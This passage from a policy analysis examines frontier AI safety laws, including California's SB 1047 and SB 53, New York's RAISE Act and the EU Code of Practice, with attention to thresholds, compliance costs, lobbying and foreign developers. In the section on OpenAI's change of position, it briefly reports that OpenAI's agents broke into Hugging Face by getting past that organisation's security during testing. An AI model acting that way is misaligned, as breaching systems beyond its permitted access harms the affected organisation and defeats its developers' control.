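The smallest company above the threshold now bears the heaviest burden relative to its revenue. It pays 2% of revenue, which is 20 times the leader's share but much easier to survive than 20%. The $10 million compliance estimate is probably also too high for today's American laws. If the paperwork costs $1.1 million and a deeper audit another $1 million, the company just over the threshold pays about 0.4% of revenue.

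SB 53 and the RAISE Act both have this kind of exemption, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes, but it isn't quite complete. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York, like California, requires a transparency report from every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. But most AI start-ups don't train such models. They build applications on other companies' models, and Davis Wright Tremaine confirms that this doesn't make them frontier developers.

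Small companies may still bear some indirect costs. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some venture capital investors worry about "indirect compliance expectations". If customers and investors get used to seeing risk assessments, they may ask an exempt start-up for one too. A company near the threshold also has to find out whether it is covered, and the law firm Morrison Foerster advises developers that do business in New York to check this first.

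A sharp threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. If crossing it costs $10 million a year and a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, it needs $50 million in additional revenue to break even. Brookings calls this a regulatory cliff and mentions concern that companies will restructure to stay under the revenue threshold. SB 53 makes that harder by counting affiliates' revenue. A legislature could also phase in the duties as revenue rises, for example by requiring a basic audit above $500 million and a deeper one above $2 billion.

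Thresholds don't remove the advantage of experience. *Certified Safe* (2024) points out that where products need approval before sale, frequent applicants tend to get faster decisions and supply less evidence. This would favour the leading companies even if they had never lobbied for the rule. Even where a law doesn't require approval, a company writing its first safety framework will probably take longer than one that has been revising its own for years.

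### The more a law exempts, the more it misses

Exempting smaller developers weakens the charge that leading developers want a law in order to raise their rivals' costs. Brookings counts only about five to eight companies subject to SB 53's main duties, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. If one of them pays $10 million to comply and an exempt competitor pays nothing, the law raises only the leader's costs, so it would be a mistake for a leader to lobby for it purely to hurt small competitors.

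But the exempt follower can also skip the safeguards and undercut the leader, which is what supporters want a law to prevent. A legislature therefore can't fully satisfy both sides, because each developer it exempts is spared the compliance costs but becomes a potential free-rider.

How much this matters depends on what a small developer can build. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a demanding rule is affordable when it covers only a few developers, because frontier models are so expensive that only well-resourced companies build them. If that were always true, exempting small developers would not compromise safety, since none of them could build anything dangerous. But SB 3261, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and need further legislation.

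The three-month lag between the leaders and the best open-weight model supports the Illinois warning. If a leader's model can help a novice make a biological weapon in January, a follower's model may be able to do so by spring. The leader may have a more capable model by then, but that doesn't reduce the danger from the follower's.

A law can make this trade-off less severe by exempting small developers from some duties and not others. If a company has only one model and a dozen engineers, writing quarterly summaries adds little safety, but testing whether the model can help with a biological attack could matter a great deal. The EU's Code comes close to this approach, letting small firms write shorter reports but still requiring them to test their models and apply safeguards. California does roughly the opposite. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in annual revenue must make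 some basic disclosures but doesn't have to say how it will manage catastrophic risk.

The government could also pay for the audits. If ten small developers each needed a $1 million audit every year, the annual bill would be $10 million, which is trivial compared with the harm a dangerous model could do. Every capable developer would then get the same inspection, and its cost couldn't drive anyone out of the market. A subsidy wouldn't cover the cost of delaying a release or adding safeguards the audit found missing, but it would address the objection about fixed costs better than an exemption does.

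### Four ways to draw the line

Legislators can base a threshold on revenue, training compute, spending or capability. The table compares how each option affects small developers and which capable followers it could miss.

| Threshold | Effect on small developers | Capable followers it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, such as $500 million | Spares everyone with low sales | A developer with rich investors and few sales, or one that gives its models away |
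| Training compute, such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations | Spares those that can't afford a large training run, but covers more of them as computing gets cheaper | A developer that reaches the same capability with less compute |
| Spending, such as $100 million to train a model | Spares cheap projects | A developer that copies a leader's methods or trains on its outputs |
| Capability, such as scores on tests of dangerous skills | Covers a small developer if its model is dangerous | Few, if the tests are good |

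Revenue is the best measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of risk. A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors and train one of the world's most capable models while having no revenue. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers that exceed both its compute and revenue thresholds, so this laboratory would be exempt from them. A law that covered developers exceeding either threshold would include the laboratory, but also large companies with no dangerous model.

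Training compute is a better guide to capability, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But followers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. A model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 next year and about 3 × 10^25 the year after. It would then be below the American threshold, though still above the EU's, without being any safer. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected that Commerce's 10^26 threshold could miss high-performing models and also burden open-source projects.

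Compute and spending are also hard to count. A developer might leave out failed training runs, or the cost of producing artificial training data. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), there is no standard method, and only two sets of public guidelines existed before its own. The European Commission drafted one, and the Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI companies, produced the other. The companies that the thresholds are meant to cover have therefore helped suggest how to count compute and spending.

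A capability threshold fits the danger best. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests defining the most advanced developers as those that have released a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. That line would fall very close to today's best follower, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose lag of 93 days is just over three months. It would also move with the frontier, so a dangerous model would become exempt once the leaders pulled far enough ahead. A fixed standard, such as whether the model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon, would avoid this problem. But a small developer would have to pay for tests just to learn whether the law covers it, unless a public body ran a cheap first screening.

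The EU combines the two approaches. Its 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if it is capable enough. That could close much of the gap, but only if someone notices the model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that regulators may have implicitly relied on there being a few leading companies they can track. The AI Office's small evaluation unit would have a harder job if capable models came from dozens of followers.

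The right threshold will also change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto, suggests choosing a threshold to suit the rule's purpose, and allows for one based on a model's impact on society. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, starting by January 2027, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The department can only recommend, so a follower that becomes dangerous while below the threshold stays exempt until legislators act.

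### What earlier rules did to small companies

Critics' favourite example is the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). For *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, the websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Overall, both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, but the effect persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

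Part of this could happen with frontier AI even if small developers are exempt. The websites choosing vendors may have seen a big name as the safer choice. A bank choosing an AI model might similarly prefer a leader with a published framework and an audit to an exempt follower with neither. The follower would then lose business even though it paid nothing to comply. Disclosure is meant to have this effect if the follower's model really is less safe, but if the bank just trusts famous companies, the law has helped the leaders for no good reason.

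Janssen, Kesler and colleagues found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), which studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. This is strong evidence that a rule can discourage entry. But the GDPR applied to people developing apps alone as well as to Google, whereas SB 53 imposes no duties on companies below its compute threshold.

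Other GDPR studies found smaller effects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites one that found a 2.1% fall in technology companies' profits. In another, firms stored 26% less data, but their total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6% because data accounts for a small share of those costs. The paper treats the unequal burden as the more robust finding, since the costs fell on small firms and the resulting concentration benefited large ones. It recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies, as SB 53 does.

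American workplace and environmental rules also helped some large companies. In *Predation through Regulation* (1987), Bartel and Thomas examined how enforcing federal safety and pollution rules affected profits and wages in manufacturing. They distinguished two ways a uniform rule can affect companies unequally. Compliance may cost one company more than another even if the agency treats them alike, or the agency may enforce the rule more strictly against some companies. They concluded that these differences could give large firms, and firms in the older industrial northern states, a competitive advantage that offset the direct cost of the rules.

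The first kind of inequality applies to any fixed cost of AI compliance, but only among the developers that a law covers. The second could work in the opposite direction. Factory inspectors had thousands of small plants to visit, while an AI regulator with few staff will probably watch the famous labs first. A careless follower might then be covered by the law but escape enforcement, which would lower its costs and make free-riding easier.

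The American meat inspection law of 1906 is politically the closest of these examples. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had disgusted the public, and the large Chicago packers wanted to restore trust in their products, especially abroad. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that they welcomed a federal law that also burdened their many small competitors. But when Senator Albert Beveridge wanted to charge the packers a fee for each animal inspected, they persuaded Congress to use public money instead, at $3 million a year.

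That benefited the big packers, who got a government seal of approval at taxpayers' expense. It also spared smaller packers the inspection fees, though they still had to bring their plants up to the federal standard. The law covered only meat sold across state lines or abroad, so a local slaughterhouse could avoid federal inspection by selling only within its own state. Congress didn't close most of that gap until 1967, when it required states to inspect local meat to a standard at least equal to the federal one.

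## What the frontier developers supported and opposed

The Chicago meatpackers wanted federal inspection but refused to pay for it. AI companies can also support regulation in general while opposing the parts that would cost them most, so their positions on particular bills are better evidence of what they want than their speeches are.

### What each explanation predicts

Leading developers that wanted to raise rivals' costs would back strict rules that cover followers and start-ups, and would oppose exemptions for any company that might soon compete with them. Companies that wanted weak rules would oppose strict bills, praise light ones and ask Congress to override state laws. Companies that already pay for safeguards and worry mainly about free-riding would ask for binding rules that make others do the same, with penalties large enough to deter violations.

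A company's position on a light disclosure law doesn't distinguish very well between these explanations. A leading developer might support the law to stop careless rivals from undercutting it, or to head off something stricter. Its position on a strict bill is more informative, because only a company that wants weak rules should oppose one. Its position on exemptions also helps. A company worried about free-riding loses little if the law exempts start-ups far behind the frontier, but a company trying to keep newcomers out would want the law to cover them.

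### SB 1047, the strict bill that failed

SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was much stricter than SB 53. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists three advocacy groups as co-sponsors, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, and records support from many technology companies and unions.

The final version of SB 1047 covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, as well as expensive modifications of those models. Supporters stressed the cost threshold. Center for AI Policy's *Governor Newsom Must Support SB 1047* called the bill "remarkably light-touch" and said it was aimed at companies with enormous training budgets, not small start-ups. But SB 1047 had no revenue threshold, so it would have covered a new company that spent more than $100 million of its investors'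 money on a training run before it had sold anything. SB 53's main duties don't apply to such a company.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut down every copy under its control. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as a biological attack that killed many people or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million in damage. It would have had to take reasonable care to prevent these harms and couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of them. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026 and incident reports within 72 hours.

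The Attorney General could have sued for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. On a $1 billion training run, the maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It argued that safety methods were too immature for detailed rules, and that the state should mainly punish developers whose carelessness led to a catastrophe. It wanted the state to penalize developers before any harm occurred only if they failed to publish and follow a safety plan, lied about the plan, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Each company would decide what its plan contained. Anthropic also wanted the bill to drop the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new agency.

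In August, legislators dropped the agency and limited penalties to violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that it thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain. The amendments made the bill less useful against free-riding, because a developer that skipped a test would have paid nothing unless harm or an imminent threat resulted.

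OpenAI opposed even the amended version of SB 1047. It argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. The second argument was weak, because the bill would have applied to any developer that did business in the state, wherever its engineers lived. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI would have had to comply.

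Business groups mostly wanted a veto. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work. CalChamber's *2025 Business Issues* (2025) objected to regulating the technology itself, but said the state chamber was open to supporting similar commitments in a later bill or an executive order. But a trade group's letter doesn't prove what each member thinks. For example, Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* states that the group's corporate partners have no vote on its positions.

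Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a developer used its model in a high-risk setting. He set up a working group on AI policy instead, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

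### What SB 53 kept

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, drew on the working group's report and passed the Senate 37 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The bill kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, the published safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the mandatory audits, the duty to take reasonable care and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

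Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 applies even more strongly to SB 53, because its revenue threshold exempts more developers. He signed SB 53 anyway, so its lighter duties probably mattered more to him than which developers it covered.

SB 53 looks a lot like the law Anthropic asked for in 2024. But by 2025 others also preferred letting developers write their own plans, and the governor's recent veto of a stricter bill gave legislators another reason to choose that approach.

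Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a state bill, before it became law, even though it preferred a federal law. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) quotes the company as saying that frontier safety is "best addressed at the federal level", and describes this as a departure from its earlier support for state action.

In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already committed to the Code, so it would have qualified. Preventing duplicate paperwork was a reasonable aim, but the proposal would also have let companies satisfy California's requirements with a voluntary agreement whose terms the state didn't control.

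### Who signed the EU's Code

The Code of Practice is the only measure that most of the large developers have clearly accepted or rejected. The European Commission listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. Besides the American companies and Mistral AI, they include Cohere, IBM, Aleph Alpha, and much smaller developers such as Pleias and the telecommunications company Fastweb. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply, so their signatures are weak evidence of its costs.

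Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta still had to meet the Act's requirements, but refusing to sign may have given it more choice over how to do so.

xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would badly harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. xAI therefore accepted the chapter with the most demanding safety work, while rejecting rules that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

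Some of the other signatories had reservations. Google warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. In 2023, Mistral and Aleph Alpha had persuaded the French and German governments to resist binding rules for general-purpose models. In July 2025, Mistral's chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, and the company signed the Code the same month. The two actions may be consistent, since a company can dislike a law and still choose the easiest way to comply with it.

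### The positions side by side

The table draws on company letters and posts, official lists and press reports. A dash means that these sources show no clear position, not that the company was neutral.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | The Code (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | State bills of 2026 | FRONTIER Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then mildly favourable | Supported | Signed | Criticised the bill, welcomed the amended law | Supported Illinois's SB 315 | — |
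| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for another way to comply, welcomed the law after signing | Signed | Welcomed the amended law | Supported SB 315, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Praised the earlier draft |
| Google | Opposed | — | Signed | Trade groups opposed | — | — |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed | Refused | Trade groups opposed | — | — |
| Microsoft | — | — | Signed | Trade group opposed | — | — |
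| xAI | Musk supported | — | Safety chapter only | — | — | — |
| Mistral | — | — | Signed | — | — | — |
| Cohere | — | — | Signed | — | — | — |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Critical | Doesn't apply | Funds a group that opposed it | Funds a group that opposes state AI rules | Funds a group that backed its sponsor |

Anthropic criticized New York's RAISE Act in 2025, when its co-founder Jack Clark said the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. A company trying to burden smaller companies would have had little reason to raise that problem in public.

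The two most active companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, both testified for Illinois's SB 315 in 2026, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), even though the bill went beyond California's law by requiring outside audits. Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of start-ups called the American Innovators Network, told legislators that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. But the bill applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so hardly any company without lawyers would need an audit. Kudon's stronger objection, which other critics shared, was that each state might add its own changes and spoil the common standard the companies wanted.

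TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that later amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. The amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, a non-profit that wants stronger rules. Legislators also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and stated that the bill didn't let private citizens sue. These changes made compliance easier, but the bill still required audits when the House passed it 110 to 0.

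### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI's public position has changed more than once. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models. The company opposed SB 1047 the following year. In March 2025 it proposed regulatory relief in return for cooperation with the US government, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026).

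By July 2026, OpenAI had adopted what it calls "reverse federalism". Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should pass matching laws until Congress adopts a national standard. He wanted those laws to require safety frameworks with published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He called the federal draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan "a productive step forward". But he warned against "policy creep" and said states shouldn't carry out highly technical reviews or manage major national security risks.

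Two months later OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Lehane also endorsed SB 813, under which California will designate independent organisations to assess AI risks, although OpenAI would still prefer the federal government to do this. He acknowledged that the company hadn't previously endorsed some of the bills it now supported, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. The same post says OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. That describes its position after Newsom signed the law, but omits that OpenAI had earlier sought an alternative route to compliance.

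The capabilities explanation is plausible, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. One of OpenAI's proposals would require a developer to promptly notify another organisation if a model got past that organisation's security during development or testing and accessed its protected systems. California's law might not have required a report of the Hugging Face break-in, so the proposal would close a gap that OpenAI had recently benefited from. A company seeking only weak rules would have had little reason to propose it.

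OpenAI had other reasons to change course. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, in The Star, 2026) reports that the incidents had led to calls for tighter regulation and that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. A company in that position may prefer a law it can help design to whatever legislators pass after the next incident. Investors also tend to dislike uncertainty, though neither company has given that as its reason.

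The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* is more sceptical, arguing that a well-resourced frontier laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list, so a federal law would cost the company little, while a smaller developer would have to build a department to comply. The objection has some force for a company just over the threshold, but a law that repeated existing practice could still stop OpenAI from backsliding.

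Lehane also says the rules shouldn't become "open-weights policy by another name". He argues that most open-weight models compete on cost, control and speed of response, not at the frontier. If Congress accepted that view too readily, it might exempt open-weight developers that are only three months behind the frontier. That exemption would leave some of OpenAI's cheapest competitors unregulated, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt by OpenAI to raise their costs. The exemption would also leave much of the free-riding problem unsolved.

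OpenAI supported preempting state laws in 2025 and still wants Congress to codify a national baseline. Lehane now says that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place", but he doesn't say whether states could exceed the federal standard.

### Lobbying budgets and campaign money

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, while OpenAI's spending almost doubled to $2.22 million, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*, which cites the Financial Times. From July to September they spent another $2.11 million and $1.53 million, as Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports from their filings. These are records for both companies, but Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter and Microsoft has spent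 at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

The totals can't show which side a company took, as Exame points out, and much of the lobbying wasn't about safety mandates. Anthropic's filing covered child safety, export controls and data centres' electricity costs, while OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight, copyright and antitrust protection for sharing information. Anthropic also had an urgent reason to discuss release rules. In June the government had moved to halt the launch of its Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

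Campaign spending was larger and easier to interpret. It went mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't give to candidates directly. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and raised more than $125 million that year, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Its donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It says it supports a national framework for AI, and its affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, wants Congress to override state laws.

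The rival network, Public First, backs candidates who want stricter oversight. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported in February that Public First hoped to raise $50 million and that Anthropic had pledged $20 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Amodei personally gave $1 million. Sledge also reports that Anthropic has given millions to a non-profit linked to the network, on condition that none of the money go to elections. Meta set up its own committees for state races, with $20 million for California and $45 million for a national group.

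Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to such groups before the 2026 midterm elections. That total includes money from both OpenAI's and Anthropic's sides, so it doesn't measure opposition to regulation. But in 2025 alone, Leading the Future raised two and a half times what Public First hoped to raise.

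The two networks spent the most on Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress. According to Sledge's analysis of federal filings, they spent $21.3 million for or against him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. This was more than twice what Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. Bores lost in June, but we can't tell from one result whether the advertising decided the race.

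The campaign against Bores began while his bill was awaiting the governor's signature. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that the bill would then have banned the release of high-risk models. Leading the Future called it an example of the "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would slow American progress. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that an affiliate spent $118,350 against Bores in one week, and that news soon followed that Governor Hochul was considering a weaker version of the bill. She later secured amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The timing suggests that the campaign may have influenced her, but trade groups were also lobbying against the bill, and California had just passed a milder law that she could copy.

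Leading the Future also supported Obernolte in his June primary, shortly before he published his federal draft with Trahan. The draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development, as the group wanted, but it also required audits. The group praised his existing record on AI, so its support doesn't show that he included either provision in return.

The AI networks' spending fell sharply after the primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge, who links the drop to public anger about data centres and jobs. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises the same analysis, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash.

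### How well each explanation fits

The leading developers' response to SB 1047 seriously weakens the claim that they have used strict mandates to raise rivals' costs. The bill would have covered some companies with no revenue, and it threatened penalties that only a rich developer could easily afford. Yet OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic asked for less enforcement. The frontier safety laws that OpenAI and Anthropic later supported largely spare smaller companies.

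A defender of the theory could reply that the companies had less to protect in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic now earn far more, and both have moved toward compulsory outside checks, as the theory would predict. An audit could also burden a mid-sized developer more than a leader. But the move also followed a series of alarming incidents, and neither company has asked legislators to lower the thresholds to cover more small developers.

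Weakening capture fits the events of 2024 and 2025 better. Most of the large developers opposed SB 1047, and several were much friendlier to light rules. OpenAI and Meta supported preemption when Congress had proposed little to replace the state laws, and Google wanted it together with a light federal framework. Leading the Future still campaigns against state laws. But opposing a strict bill isn't capture if the bill would do more harm than good, and some people with no stake in the companies thought SB 1047 would.

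The theory doesn't explain Illinois as well. OpenAI and Anthropic supported a bill there that required audits, though they could have pointed to SB 53 and opposed anything stricter. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, who represents much of Silicon Valley, says both large developers and safety advocates now support disclosure and third-party auditing. Perhaps the companies decided that audits were cheap, or that opposing them would lead to something worse.

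The free-riding explanation fits Anthropic best. It has asked for rules that would hold its rivals to practices it says it already follows. It opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, even though the ban would have saved it money. The amendments it sought to SB 1047 fit less well, because a company worried about careless rivals should have wanted the state to act before an accident. Anthropic may have believed in 2024 that bad rules were the bigger danger. Amodei's recent proposal to let the government block dangerous models suggests that the company is now more willing to risk bad rules.

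OpenAI also tested its models and had a written safety framework in 2024, yet it opposed the bill that would have done the most to require such work from developers that skipped it. So paying for safeguards isn't enough to make a company want a mandate. The company also has to believe that rivals are gaining by skipping safeguards and that the mandate would stop them at an acceptable cost.

Andreessen Horowitz's opposition to mandates makes sense for an investor in start-ups that might have to comply one day. But Brockman, the president of a leading developer, funds the same campaign. The Next Web notes that the money is his own, not OpenAI's, and that both sets of positions are consistent if the aim is to choose which state rules survive. So investors in new companies have sometimes fought on the same side as industry leaders, which we wouldn't expect if the leaders were simply trying to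 shut out newcomers.

Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 doesn't fit any of the explanations neatly. xAI was behind OpenAI at the time and would soon have faced the same duties with fewer resources to meet them. Musk had warned about AI for years, so his support may have been sincere. A company that is behind can also gain from a law that delays the leader's next release.

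## Foreign and open-weight developers beyond the reach of the rules

A mandate does little for a careful developer if the law can't reach the rival it fears. The rival may be abroad and have no property a court could seize. It may fall below the law's thresholds, though legislators can change those without another country's consent. Or it may have released its model's weights, so anyone can alter and run the model. Moonshot AI and several of the other developers closest behind the leaders are both Chinese and open-weight.

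### What a bound leader loses to an unbound rival

In the earlier example of two developers, safeguards cost 10. If only one developer skips them, it takes 20 from its rival. Each developer that skips them also causes accidents that cost both developers 15. The last column shows how much the two developers keep in total.

| | Leader keeps | Rival keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 70 | 70 | 140 |
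| Law binds only the leader | 55 | 105 | 160 |
| Law binds both | 90 | 90 | 180 |

The leader is 15 worse off than without a law, but the two companies together are 20 better off. The lost sales only move money from one company to the other, while the 10 spent on safeguards prevents accidents that would have cost the two companies 30. The public is probably safer too. Even if accidents grow with sales, the rival's larger business would cause losses of 36, compared with 60 when both developers are careless.

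A government could therefore have good reason to pass a law that the leader has good reason to oppose. If the leader doesn't know whether the law will bind its rival, the leader gains on average only if the chance that the rival will be bound is above about 43%.

A careless foreign rival can also influence companies that the law binds. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, European officials feared a race to the bottom, in which companies would cut corners on basic safeguards to release similar models quickly, according to *DeepSeek*, from the think tank CSIS.

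### Which laws apply abroad

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. The Act's recitals count offering a model as a direct download as one way of placing it on the market. A developer in Beijing that posts its weights on a public website can therefore have duties under the Act without an office or a paying customer in Europe.

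Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint a representative there before placing a model on the EU market, according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The representative must do more than receive mail, as Slaughter and May point out, and the duty adds staffing and liability costs. If the representative has reason to believe that the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the AI Office somebody in Europe to question, but a developer that ignores the rest of the Act can also ignore the requirement to appoint a representative.

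Open-source developers get a partial exemption from the AI Act. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* explains that they don't have to maintain technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative. They must still comply with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. According to *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*, developers are exempt from appointing a representative only if they let people use, change and redistribute the model, and publish its parameters and information about its architecture and use. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so on paper an open-weight frontier model gets no easier treatment than a closed one.

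A foreign developer might try to avoid the Act by forbidding people to use its model in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European company that builds the model into its own product then counts as the model's provider. Regulators can enforce the Act against that company, but the company may know little about how the developer trained the model.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power it has used, with no condition on where the company is based. Alibaba would be a large frontier developer if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, because its revenue is far above the $500 million threshold. A Chinese start-up might be below that threshold. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, applied to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which could include a Chinese model that New Yorkers use.

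Enforcing either law abroad would be difficult. California's Attorney General would have to persuade a court that a foreign company had enough dealings with the state to be sued there, and then collect any penalty. A company with no American assets could ignore a $1 million penalty, much as a company too poor to pay damages can ignore a claim for them.

### What Chinese developers do without signing the Code

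The large Chinese developers missing from the European Commission's list of signatories may comply with the AI Act in another way, but there is little public evidence that they do. Some of the AI Office's first requests for information went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined its informal talks on compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

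EU commissioner Virkkunen said about ten companies received questions about safety and about 20 about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reports that she confirmed Chinese companies were among the recipients, and Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) adds that the requests to them were binding. Neither article names the Chinese companies.

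DeepSeek has already changed its service for one European regulator. Italy's competition authority objected that the company's warning about false answers was too vague and wasn't in Italian. In December 2025 the authority accepted DeepSeek's promise to add permanent Italian warnings and work on reducing the errors, as Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports. But a separate Italian ban on DeepSeek was still in force a year after it began. *DeepSeek One Year Later* attributes the company's uneven response to regulators partly to how much leverage each one had and how much the company stood to earn. A warning banner is also much cheaper than a delayed release, so the Italian case is weak evidence of whether DeepSeek would accept expensive safeguards.

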